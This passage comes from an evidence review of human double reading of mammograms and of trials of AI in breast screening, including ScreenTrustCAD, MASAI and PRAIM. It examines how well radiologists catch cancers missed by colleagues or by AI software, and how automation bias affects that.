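Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. Half of the crews in the aircraft experiment were a single student, and the other half had a pilot and a co-pilot. The experimenters told both members of a pair to monitor the aircraft, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do.

The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as individuals did and followed about as many wrong instructions. Across all the crews, the average was 3.25 wrong instructions followed out of six. If two people had each independently followed wrong instructions at that rate, and either could have stopped the other, a pair would have followed fewer than two.

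The members of each pair were far from independent, because both saw the same instructions from the same aid and each knew the other was watching. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, which was a distraction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that putting a second person beside the first won't halve the errors, but it did not test a second person who works separately and cannot see what the first person or the machine decided.

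## Double reading of mammograms before AI

European screening programmes with two readers recorded what each reader found long before AI arrived, and their figures are the largest record of a required second read in medicine. The second reader was looking for cancers that a colleague had missed, so the figures are direct evidence of how well people catch each other's mistakes. Applying them to how well people would catch an AI program's mistakes relies on analogy.

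Rules on double reading differ between countries. In England double reading is mandatory, and *Breast screening* adds that services should ideally pair inexperienced readers with experienced ones. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) make only a conditional recommendation for double reading. Spanish regions set their own policy, and of the eight covered in *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening*, four used two readers and four used one. In the United States, neither federal mammography law nor the Food and Drug Administration requires a second read, as Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) note in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. Professional societies and individual centres decide, and second reads are rare. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography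 make sense?* quotes an editorial that calls this the American "single-reader paradigm".

Where double reading is required, staff can follow the rule almost perfectly. Of the 1,207,633 screenings in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' English trial, only 1,520 (about one in 800) had a single reader. The national computer system probably helps by presenting each batch of mammograms to both readers. With coverage this close to complete, the main unknown is the detection rate on review.

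### What a second reader finds

In the south of the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion, and the programme recalls any woman whom either of them flags, so it is easy to count what the second reader adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 consecutive screens, read by 13 radiologists who each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

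Adding a second read therefore increased cancer detections by 13% and recalls by 21%. Finding each extra cancer took about 1,200 second reads and produced 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer that a first reader found. Second readers caught less than one missed cancer per 1,000 reads, compared with seven misses per 1,000 for the blinded reader in the worked example, where errors were unrealistically common.

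In England, disagreements between the two readers go to arbitration, which reduces the number of women recalled. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. First readers wanted to recall 38,295 women, and second readers flagged others, bringing the total to 49,857. Arbitrators then sent about 17,000 back to routine screening, leaving 32,863 recalls, 14% fewer than the first readers had wanted. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged.

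So the English arrangement found more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because arbitrators may have cleared some women with cancer whom a first reader working alone would have recalled. Those cancers would not be counted in the 7,055.

Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, found less support for double reading. They used 28,636 screens from a programme in Barcelona, where two radiologists read each mammogram and settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Double reading found 148 cancers, and the first reader alone would have found 137. They reported no significant difference in the detection rate (P = 0.768) and suggested that single reading could save money without much loss.

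| Programme | Screens | Cancers, first reader alone | Cancers, two readers | Change in cancers | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Netherlands, no arbitration | 99,013 | 616 | 698 | +13% | +21% |
| England, arbitration | 805,206 | 6,428 | 7,055 | +10% | −14% |
| Barcelona, consensus or arbitration | 28,636 | 137 | 148 | +8% | +3% |

The three results are fairly similar. Barcelona's 8% gain is close to England's 10%, but it is based on 11 cancers, compared with 627 in England. Posso and colleagues acknowledged that their study may have been too small to detect the difference they expected. Their P value also comes from a test designed for separate groups of women, although all the counts came from the same mammograms. Coolen and colleagues used a paired test, which suits such data better. Sensitivity in the Barcelona study did differ significantly, at 94.8% for two readers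 and 87.8% for one (P = 0.027), so the study is not evidence that the second reader found nothing.

Its stronger argument is about cost. Each additional cancer found by double reading cost €16,684, about twice the average of €8,287 for a cancer found by single reading. The Dutch programme would save less by dropping the second reader, because a screening examination there cost €66 in 2014 and Coolen and colleagues estimated the radiologists' share at under a tenth of that.

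The cancers that only the second reader caught tended to be smaller or of lower grade. In the Dutch series, 59% of the invasive ones were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. The extra cancers in the English data were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but some of these would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does not help her.

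Interval cancers offer a partial answer, since women usually discover them through symptoms. If the second reader found only harmless cancers, the number of interval cancers would stay the same. The European Commission panel pooled three studies with 235,708 mammograms and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading (95% confidence interval 5% to 36%), so at least some of the extra cancers would have surfaced within a year or two. The panel's recommendation was only conditional, partly because those studies used film, which digital mammography has since replaced. Ten members voted to call the benefit "small" and nine "moderate". The panel thought double reading helped more where readers had less experience.

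### How often two readers miss the same cancer

The Dutch series allows a rough estimate of how independent two readers are. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers over the two years after screening, which, together with the cancers found at screening, made 866 known cancers. The first readers found 616 of these, or 71%, and missed 250. If the second readers had found the same share of those 250, they would have found about 178. They found 82, or 33%.

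Part of that gap is not due to the readers, because some of the interval cancers were not visible at screening. The Dutch series doesn't record how many. In the English data, about 20% of interval cancers showed some visible change at screening, and 7% showed a cancer that most readers would have caught. Applying those shares to the 162 Dutch interval cancers gives about 32 and 11 cases.

| Interval cancers counted as visible | Cancers the first reader missed | Share of these the second reader found | Share of all cancers the first reader found |
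|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 | 250 | 33% | 71% |
| 32 (20%) | 120 | 68% | 84% |
| 11 (7%) | 99 | 83% | 86% |

In each row, the second reader catches a smaller share of the first reader's misses than the first reader caught of cancers in general, as one would expect if some cancers are hard for everybody to see. The size of the gap is uncertain. The last row, where the readers look almost independent, overstates how many misses the second reader catches, because it leaves out the subtle cancers that both readers missed and keeps the subtle ones that somebody found. English women are screened every three years and Dutch women every two, so fewer of the Dutch interval cancers may have been new growth. The share of visible misses that a blinded second reader catches is probably well above 33%, which is best treated as a minimum.

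Cooper and colleagues' English records include 11,860 known cancers, counting interval cancers over three years. First readers flagged 8,783 of them (74%) and missed 3,077. The second reader, with arbitration, caught 873 of the missed cancers (28%). That is slightly lower than the Dutch figure, perhaps because arbitrators overruled some correct recalls, or because a third year gives new cancers more time to grow.

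The detection rate on review is therefore lower than a reader's overall sensitivity, which is consistent with the catch-rate model. Human review would work better if a program missed different cancers from the ones people find difficult, but these figures can't show whether that is the case.

Averages also do not show how widely the quality of checking varies between readers working under the same requirement. *Variations in screening outcome among pairs of screening radiologists* compared 26 pairs who read 310,906 Dutch mammograms under one rule, with the second reader able to see the first reader's decision. The least sensitive pair found 55% of cancers (confidence interval 45% to 65%) and the most sensitive found 82% (73% to 90%). Chance exaggerates the extremes among 26 pairs, but these two intervals do not overlap.

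### When the second reader can see the first decision

A second reader who knows the first reader's decision might go along with it. Cooper and colleagues could test this because only some English services hide the first decision. They modelled the second reader's decision, allowing for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres. These are their estimates for a woman attending her first screen.

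| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision visible | Second reader recalls, blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Normal | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that a colleague had done so, but seeing that a colleague had judged the mammogram normal made no difference. The latter finding contrasts surprisingly with Taib and colleagues' experiment, in which readers missed many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

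The raw counts are consistent with this. Unblinded second readers, with arbitration, recovered 584 of the 2,020 cancers that first readers had missed (29%), and blinded ones recovered 289 of 1,057 (27%), a difference well within chance. On these numbers, hiding the first opinion did not help second readers find the cancers that first readers had missed, which are the ones that matter most to a second read.

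One reason may be that "unblinded" second readers could see the first reader's opinion but may not have looked. English readers are told to judge each batch independently, and according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues they have to open the patient's record to find the other opinion. An AI's marks appear on the image itself. A colleague's "normal" also carries little information, since first readers clear about 95% of women, and an experienced second reader knows the job is to find the exceptions.

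In most English centres, a woman whom both readers recall goes straight to further tests, so if the second reader simply copies the first reader's recall, arbitrators get no chance to clear her. Services with blinded second readers recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration, against 4.16% elsewhere, and 22.1% of the women they recalled had cancer, against 20.6% elsewhere.

Blinding may not fully explain that. First readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded services, 5.09% against 5.35%, although they had no earlier opinion to copy. Perhaps those services had better readers. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a first reader may behave differently when a colleague will see the decision. They found a similar drop in recalls when they looked only at six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation.

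An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found that blinding mattered more. The screening region alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, and recalled every woman either reader flagged. With blinding, sensitivity rose from 76% to 83%, interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens, and recalls rose from 2.9% to 3.3%.

The two countries handle disagreement differently, which might explain why the results differ. When a Dutch second reader saw that a colleague had read a mammogram as normal but flagged it anyway, the woman was sent to hospital on that one opinion, whereas in England she was only sent to arbitration. Disagreeing is easier when somebody else makes the final decision, so English readers may have had less reason to defer to the first reader. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the Dutch difference in cancers detected at screening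 was not statistically significant.

Arbitration can also cause cancers to be missed. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle the disagreements using the old mammograms, the estimated sensitivity of blinded reading fell from 83% to 76%, because the third reader dismissed some women with cancer whom one of the first two readers had flagged. Arbitrators may be more careful in a working clinic, where their decisions affect patients' care.

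Separate opinions also reveal individual readers' misses quickly. When one reader flags a cancer and the other does not, the service learns of the miss as soon as the test results arrive. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, an audit template, recommends giving these results to each reader and having all readers review the cancers that only one reader found.

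### Whether readers tire during a batch

Reading mammograms is repetitive, and psychologists have often found that people detect less the longer they do a repetitive search. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed a large randomised trial, CO-OPS, to test whether this happens in screening and whether changing the reading order could reduce the harm. In England, readers work through mammograms in batches of about 35 women. Both readers normally take a batch in the same order, so if both tire, two tired people read the last mammograms. For half of the batches in the trial, the computer system reversed the order for one reader, so that each began with the woman the other read last.

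The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. It made no difference whether the two readers read the mammograms in the same order or in opposite orders. Centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and in 0.87% when they were the same, and the readers disagreed about equally often. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision.

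The likely reason is that there was little fatigue to correct. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that a first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). First readers did recall fewer women as a batch went on, from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the 40th case, so they raised fewer false alarms with no measurable increase in missed cancers.

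Detection did not seem to fall later in the day either. Centres found cancer in 0.85% of women both when the batch was the first of the day for both readers and when it was a later batch for both.

These results are reassuring about required review, with some limits. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the median reader did two batches a day. Laboratory studies usually find that most of the decline happens within 25 to 35 minutes, so a longer session might have given different results. The readers also had to audit their performance against their peers and take an annual test, and their centres reviewed interval cancers every month. A hospital that tells busy doctors to approve AI output may provide none of this supervision.

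Detection that stays steady across a batch may also have been low from the start. If expecting to find nothing lowers detection, as Evans and colleagues' study with planted mammograms suggested, a reader who already has that expectation at the first case would show no further decline by the 40th. Nor was a trial of reading order designed to detect the effects of habits that form over months and years.

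### Required against chosen second reads

No programme has compared a required second read with one left to the reader's choice. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, 2001) reported that about half of the countries that used mammography had already adopted double reading, though there was little direct evidence on how well it worked in national programmes. Researchers have since measured what a second reader adds and compared blinded readers with unblinded ones, but in all of these studies a rule decided which women got a second read.

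Two results provide some evidence on how to choose cases for a second reading. Posso and colleagues estimated the effect of using two readers in the Barcelona programme only for women attending for the first time, whose mammograms are harder to read because there are no earlier ones for comparison. These women made up 21% of the screens. The strategy would have found only one of the 11 extra cancers, while a random 21% of screens would have been expected to include two or three. The numbers are tiny and the gap could be luck, but there is no sign that selecting first-time attenders picked out the errors. This result gives an s of about 0.09 in the catch-rate model.

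The Dutch programme had a more successful cue. The mammographers who take the images also note whether they would recall the woman. If a mammographer was suspicious but both radiologists had cleared the woman, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 more recalls, and six of those women (27%) had cancer, twice the proportion among the women whom only the second reader recalled. Nearly every woman had already had both reads, though, so the supervisor saw only women whom two radiologists had cleared. The supervisor found fewer than 4% of the 168 known cancers that both radiologists had missed.

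This third look depended on somebody's suspicion, as voluntary checking does, but it was required, because the rule sent every such case to the supervisor. It also shows that a well-targeted check can find errors in a large share of the cases it covers and still miss most errors overall. Many of the 168 were probably invisible at the time, so the low share caught is less damning than it looks.

Comparing countries is a weaker test of double reading than a trial. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give figures for the United States, where usually only one person reads each mammogram. Screening there finds 4.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and 0.9 more are found before the next screen. On these figures, American screening finds 82% of cancers, compared with about 75% in Britain. But the British figure includes cancers found over the three years between screens, and the American figure covers only one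 year, so many more new cancers have time to appear in Britain. American screening also gives false alarms to 9.3% of women each time, against 3.3% in Britain, and readers who recall more women usually find more cancers, whether or not a second person reads the mammogram.

The Dutch, English and Spanish figures don't directly compare one reader with two, because the "single reader" was always the first of two and knew it. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague as backup. If they would take more care alone, the figures overstate how much the second read adds.

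In the terms of the catch-rate model, double reading had near-complete coverage, and blinded Dutch readers had a detection rate on review of at least 33%. The evidence does not show what the detection rate would be if readers chose their own cases, or what share of the errors those cases would include. A trial could measure both. CO-OPS used software that centres already had to assign 37,724 batches of mammograms automatically to different reading orders, but every batch was due a second read.

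## AI in breast screening: trials and deployments

Health services have now tried AI on the mammograms of several hundred thousand women, and most trials report that screening with AI finds more cancers. The total includes cancers that the AI found after people had missed them, which show how well software checks people. Only the cancers that people found after the AI had missed them measure human review of AI.

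### Counting each side's misses

In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI program each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' decisions (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's results in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

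The hospital found 269 cancers this way. The AI had flagged 246 of them, including 19 that both radiologists had missed. At least one radiologist had flagged 250, including 23 that the AI had missed.

The AI and the first radiologist together flagged 261 cancers, so the first radiologist caught 15 of the 23 that the AI missed, and the second caught the other eight. A single blinded reader therefore caught 65% of the AI's known misses. The real rate is probably lower, because the count leaves out cancers that all three missed, which are found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round.

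| Who reads | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 | 615 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 reads, and caused 680 more false alarms, about 45 per extra cancer. Adding a second radiologist found another eight, or one for every 6,900 reads, with 19 false alarms per extra cancer. In the Dutch programme without AI, a second reader found a missed cancer about once in 1,200 reads, with 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer. The comparison is rough because the Dutch readers had more cancers to find and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Still, the gap suggests that radiologists find fewer cancers per hour when checking this AI than when checking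 a colleague.

How much people can add also depends on the threshold the hospital sets for the AI to flag a mammogram. The Stockholm program flagged 5.7% of mammograms. With a lower threshold, it would have missed fewer cancers and left fewer for people to catch, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography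 Screening*).

The radiologists could see the score from the start, both in their worklist and next to the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which the radiologists were told to do at the end of the reading. About 1% of mammograms were flagged as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

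Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on interval cancers over at least two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
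| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group therefore needed 44% fewer readings. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the rate of interval cancers would not be more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show a reduction.

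The difference in sensitivity (p = 0.031) came mostly from cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more of these in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the known total was about 420 with AI and 355 without. Chance may explain some of this gap. The rest presumably reflects cancers in the control group that were still undetected two years later. Later screening will find some of those, and some might never have caused harm.

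In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial never varied the requirement that somebody must look. It removed the second read for about 92% of the AI group, but also gave radiologists the risk scores, the marks and the instruction about extra-high-risk cases. If the marks revealed more cancers than the missing second readers would have found, detection would rise even though second readers were useful. Because the trial cannot separate these effects, it does not establish that programmes can safely cut back human review.

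The AI's score, not the radiologists, determined which cases got a second read. A cancer that the AI scored low could therefore reach a second reader only if the first was worried enough to refer it to a consensus meeting. In the catch-rate model, s is zero for the second read of the AI's misses, so the single required reader has to catch them.

Hernström and colleagues intended the AI's scores to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is likely, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is unlikely. This uses the effect that Evans and colleagues measured with planted mammograms, where readers missed more cancers when cancer was rare. When the AI gives a cancer a low score, however, the bias works against the patient, because the only radiologist reading the mammogram has just seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

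Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 244 cancers, 208 of them in women with an AI score of 10 and 30 in women with a score of 8 or 9. The other six were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 of these mammograms they read. The low yield may mean that the AI misses very few visible cancers, or that its scores lead radiologists to overlook some of them.

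The MASAI team has planned an analysis that could help settle this. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said the team was running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. This would show how many cancers two radiologists find among low-score women without knowing the score. If they find clearly more than six per 30,000, the AI group's readers were probably missing some. The comparison would still not separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of losing the second reader. The team does not appear to have published the result by early December 2026.

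### PRAIM: compulsory reading with optional AI

In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. The PRAIM study kept this requirement but let each radiologist choose, for each mammogram, between a viewer with AI and their usual viewer without it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues reported on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI viewer for the report, and for 59% of that group only one radiologist had.

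The program tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see these tags in the worklist before opening the image. It classified 1.5% as highly suspicious and gave the rest no label.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and recalled slightly fewer women. Before adjustment, the AI group had only a slightly higher detection rate (6.4 per 1,000, compared with 6.0) and a considerably higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and helped design it and write it up, although Eisemann and colleagues have published their data and code.

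The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose which mammograms to read in the AI viewer. Some used it for all the mammograms tagged normal, which it could show one after another for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, mostly for practical reasons. The AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, which helps with difficult cases. Consensus conferences also ran more smoothly if everybody had marked the images in the same software, and many colleagues weren't using the AI viewer.

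This habit changed the overall figures only modestly. At least one reader used the AI viewer for 59% of the mammograms tagged normal and for 53% of the others. But Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a gap as small as 67% versus 62% would make the two groups' detection rates differ by nearly 14% even if AI had no effect.

Radiologists in PRAIM could choose whether to use the AI, but both human reads were compulsory, so the study did not test voluntary checking. It does show that convenience can affect how professionals use their discretion, since the radiologists sorted cases partly by which software was more convenient. If radiologists were free to choose which AI results to check, convenience could affect that choice too, and it has no obvious connection with where the AI is wrong.

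Radiologists using the AI viewer also spent 43% less time on mammograms tagged normal than on the others, with means of 39 and 67 seconds. The medians were 16 seconds for normal-tagged mammograms and 30 seconds for unlabelled ones. Some of this difference would exist without the tags, because normal mammograms are easier to read. The software could not record reading times in the control group, so there is no way to tell how much the tags themselves sped up reading.

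### The cancers among "normal" mammograms

PRAIM comes closest to measuring what people catch after an AI has tagged a mammogram normal, because the AI analysed every woman's images, including those in the control group. The table compares outcomes for the women whose mammograms the AI tagged normal, with percentages and rates calculated from the study's counts.

| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
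|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Had a biopsy | 82 (0.53 per 1,000) | 86 (0.80 per 1,000) |
| Had cancer | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

The radiologists in the AI group found these cancers at a little over half the control group's rate. At that group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. One would expect this result if the tag made readers less alert, as the absence of an AI flag seemed to do in the laboratory experiments.

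This comparison should be treated with caution because the counts are small and the figures are unadjusted. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to 1.00, so the data are only just compatible with no difference. The radiologists' own choice of viewer also determined the groups. Often only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, which should weaken any effect of the tag. A radiologist who chose the usual viewer may already have seen the tag in the worklist.

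Both groups sent about 5% of normal-tagged mammograms to a consensus conference, which also suggests that the AI group's readers had not stopped looking, since they would presumably have referred fewer cases if they had. This is less reassuring given that the AI group referred more of the mammograms without the normal tag, 23% compared with 18% in the control group. The alerts on highly suspicious mammograms account for only a small part of that gap. The normal tag may therefore have discouraged referrals by readers who otherwise tended to refer more, or readers at the sites that used AI most may have had different referral habits.

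Alternatively, a radiologist who noticed something odd on a normal-tagged mammogram may have switched to the usual viewer to report it. That would move cancers from the AI group to the control group without anyone missing a cancer. It probably didn't happen often. Eisemann and colleagues excluded just one examination because a radiologist had seen an AI alert and then reported the case in the other viewer.

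A randomised trial could answer this question by hiding the normal tags from half of the readers. If the true rates were 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 260,000 normal-tagged women in each group, or roughly 920,000 screened women in total. That is nearly nine times the size of MASAI, but smaller than the English trial of reading order.

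In the AI group, two radiologists were required to read each of these 154,891 mammograms, which came to about 15,500 reads per cancer found. At a mean of 39 seconds per read, each cancer took about 170 hours of reading to find. For each cancer found, 94 women were also recalled unnecessarily.

Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The number of mammograms to read would fall by 57%, and recalls would be 15% below the control group's. Cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every mammogram.

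Such a comparison can understate the value of human review. It subtracts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found when many of them had seen the tag. At the control group's rate, it would have subtracted 36. The total also stays high because of cancers that the AI flagged to people, and a programme could keep that gain while still having people read every mammogram.

### An alert that requires an answer

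PRAIM's software had a separate feature, the safety net, for the 1.5% of mammograms it classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a mammogram without any AI marks. If the radiologist judged it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area highlighted, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

In the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other reader might have flagged some of them. A typical reading with an alert took 99 seconds, so the radiologists don't seem to have dismissed it automatically.

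The 204 cancers are cases of the AI checking people, so they do not measure how well people check AI. They are still useful evidence about how to design a required check. The safety net requires radiologists to reconsider a specific area after they have formed their own view, and they cannot skip this step. When a mammogram was tagged normal, however, radiologists saw the tag before forming a view, the tag pointed to no specific area, and a radiologist who agreed with it had no further question to answer.

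Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They withheld the suspicious marks until after the first judgement partly to limit automation bias, and they suggest that the normal tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. As with MASAI's risk scores, that approach puts at risk the few women whose cancers the AI has wrongly cleared.

Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, because some of those women may have had cancers that will appear before or at their next screen. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow them for two to three years. The 45 cancers found across the two groups include only those that a radiologist caught, so the same follow-up should also help to show how many of the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

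### When only the AI suspects cancer

At the Stockholm hospital, the AI flagged many mammograms that both radiologists cleared. The two radiologists at the consensus discussion could see that only the AI had flagged these cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of their decisions.

| Who had flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
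|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman if only one radiologist had flagged her than if only the AI had. But among the women they recalled, those flagged only by the AI were six times as likely to have cancer. When women who were not recalled are included, about 10 in 1,000 AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about five in 1,000 flags from a single radiologist.

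This looks like too little trust in the AI, the opposite of automation bias. Dembrower and colleagues think that the panels were more inclined to judge scans normal because they knew that two colleagues had already looked and seen nothing. But the AI may also have picked up signs that radiologists find hard to see, which would leave a panel with less evidence to judge by even if it trusted the AI completely. The important number is how many of the roughly 1,800 women the panels sent home had cancer, which only follow-up can show. The high share of cancers among the recalled women doesn't settle the question, since the panels presumably recalled the most convincing cases.

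In another deployment, reported in Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, radiologists recalled only one woman from the 1,135 cases that the AI alone had flagged, and she did not have cancer. The radiologists also found eight cancers that the AI had not flagged, while the AI found none that they had missed. The AI could not compare mammograms with earlier ones, as radiologists do, which may have caused many of its false alarms. But with only one recall on the AI's advice, there was almost no chance of finding a cancer that the radiologists had missed.

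Radiologists in the MASAI trial were also willing to overrule the AI. They were told to recall women with an extra-high-risk flag unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness with keeping false alarms low.

Radiologists in working clinics readily reject an AI's alarms, but they may not be equally good at noticing what it misses. A cancer the AI misses reaches a panel only if a reader has flagged it. The Stockholm readers had to make that judgement without seeing the AI's result, and their panels recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. The panels seem to have given considerable weight to the readers' separate, earlier opinions even when the AI had flagged nothing. However, this produced many false alarms, since only one in 40 of those recalled women had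 cancer.

### Guidance on replacing a reader

Italy has moved furthest towards letting AI replace some human reading. Ten scientific societies have recommended that AI decide which mammograms go to one radiologist and which to two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, told Il Sole 24 Ore, in *Oncological prevention*, that European recommendations had until then given AI a role alongside two radiologists reading independently.

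The Italian approach resembles MASAI's. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the AI's score now determines whether it gets a second read. Because the radiologist does not make that choice, the checking is not voluntary. Reserving second reads for the women most likely to have cancer makes good use of scarce radiologists, but women whose cancers the AI has scored low do not get one.

Replacing the second reader with AI for every woman may save less work than triage like MASAI's. Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed both approaches in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and concluded that such triage consistently halves the workload, while replacing the second reader may just move work to arbitration. The Stockholm figures partly support this. With one radiologist and the AI, 4,972 mammograms would have gone to a consensus discussion, 21% more than with two radiologists,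 but that increase is small compared with the 55,581 readings saved.

The GEMINI study modelled several of these workflows. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one form of triage, with the AI as second reader for some women, would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. A more cautious version would have cut it by 37% and missed none. Because the workflows were only modelled, the study can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew that no colleague would read the same images after them.

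*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with a Korean study in which single readers used AI. Its pooled estimate is that 13% more cancers were found with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

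German screening still required two human readers during PRAIM, but Alexander Katalinic, one of the study's senior researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that the evidence from PRAIM and MASAI justifies dropping human double reading when a programme uses AI. The PRAIM paper recommends guidelines on when this would be acceptable, taking the legal implications into account. Britain is running a much larger trial, EDITH. It will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites and examine where AI fits best, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*

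Removing human readers would be a much bigger step. In Stockholm, the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, 246 against 250, with 47% fewer recalls. But Dembrower and colleagues point out that doctors would then never see most mammograms, which raises questions about responsibility, public acceptance and how new radiologists would learn. They also say that the AI would first need to take account of earlier mammograms and any symptoms the woman reports.

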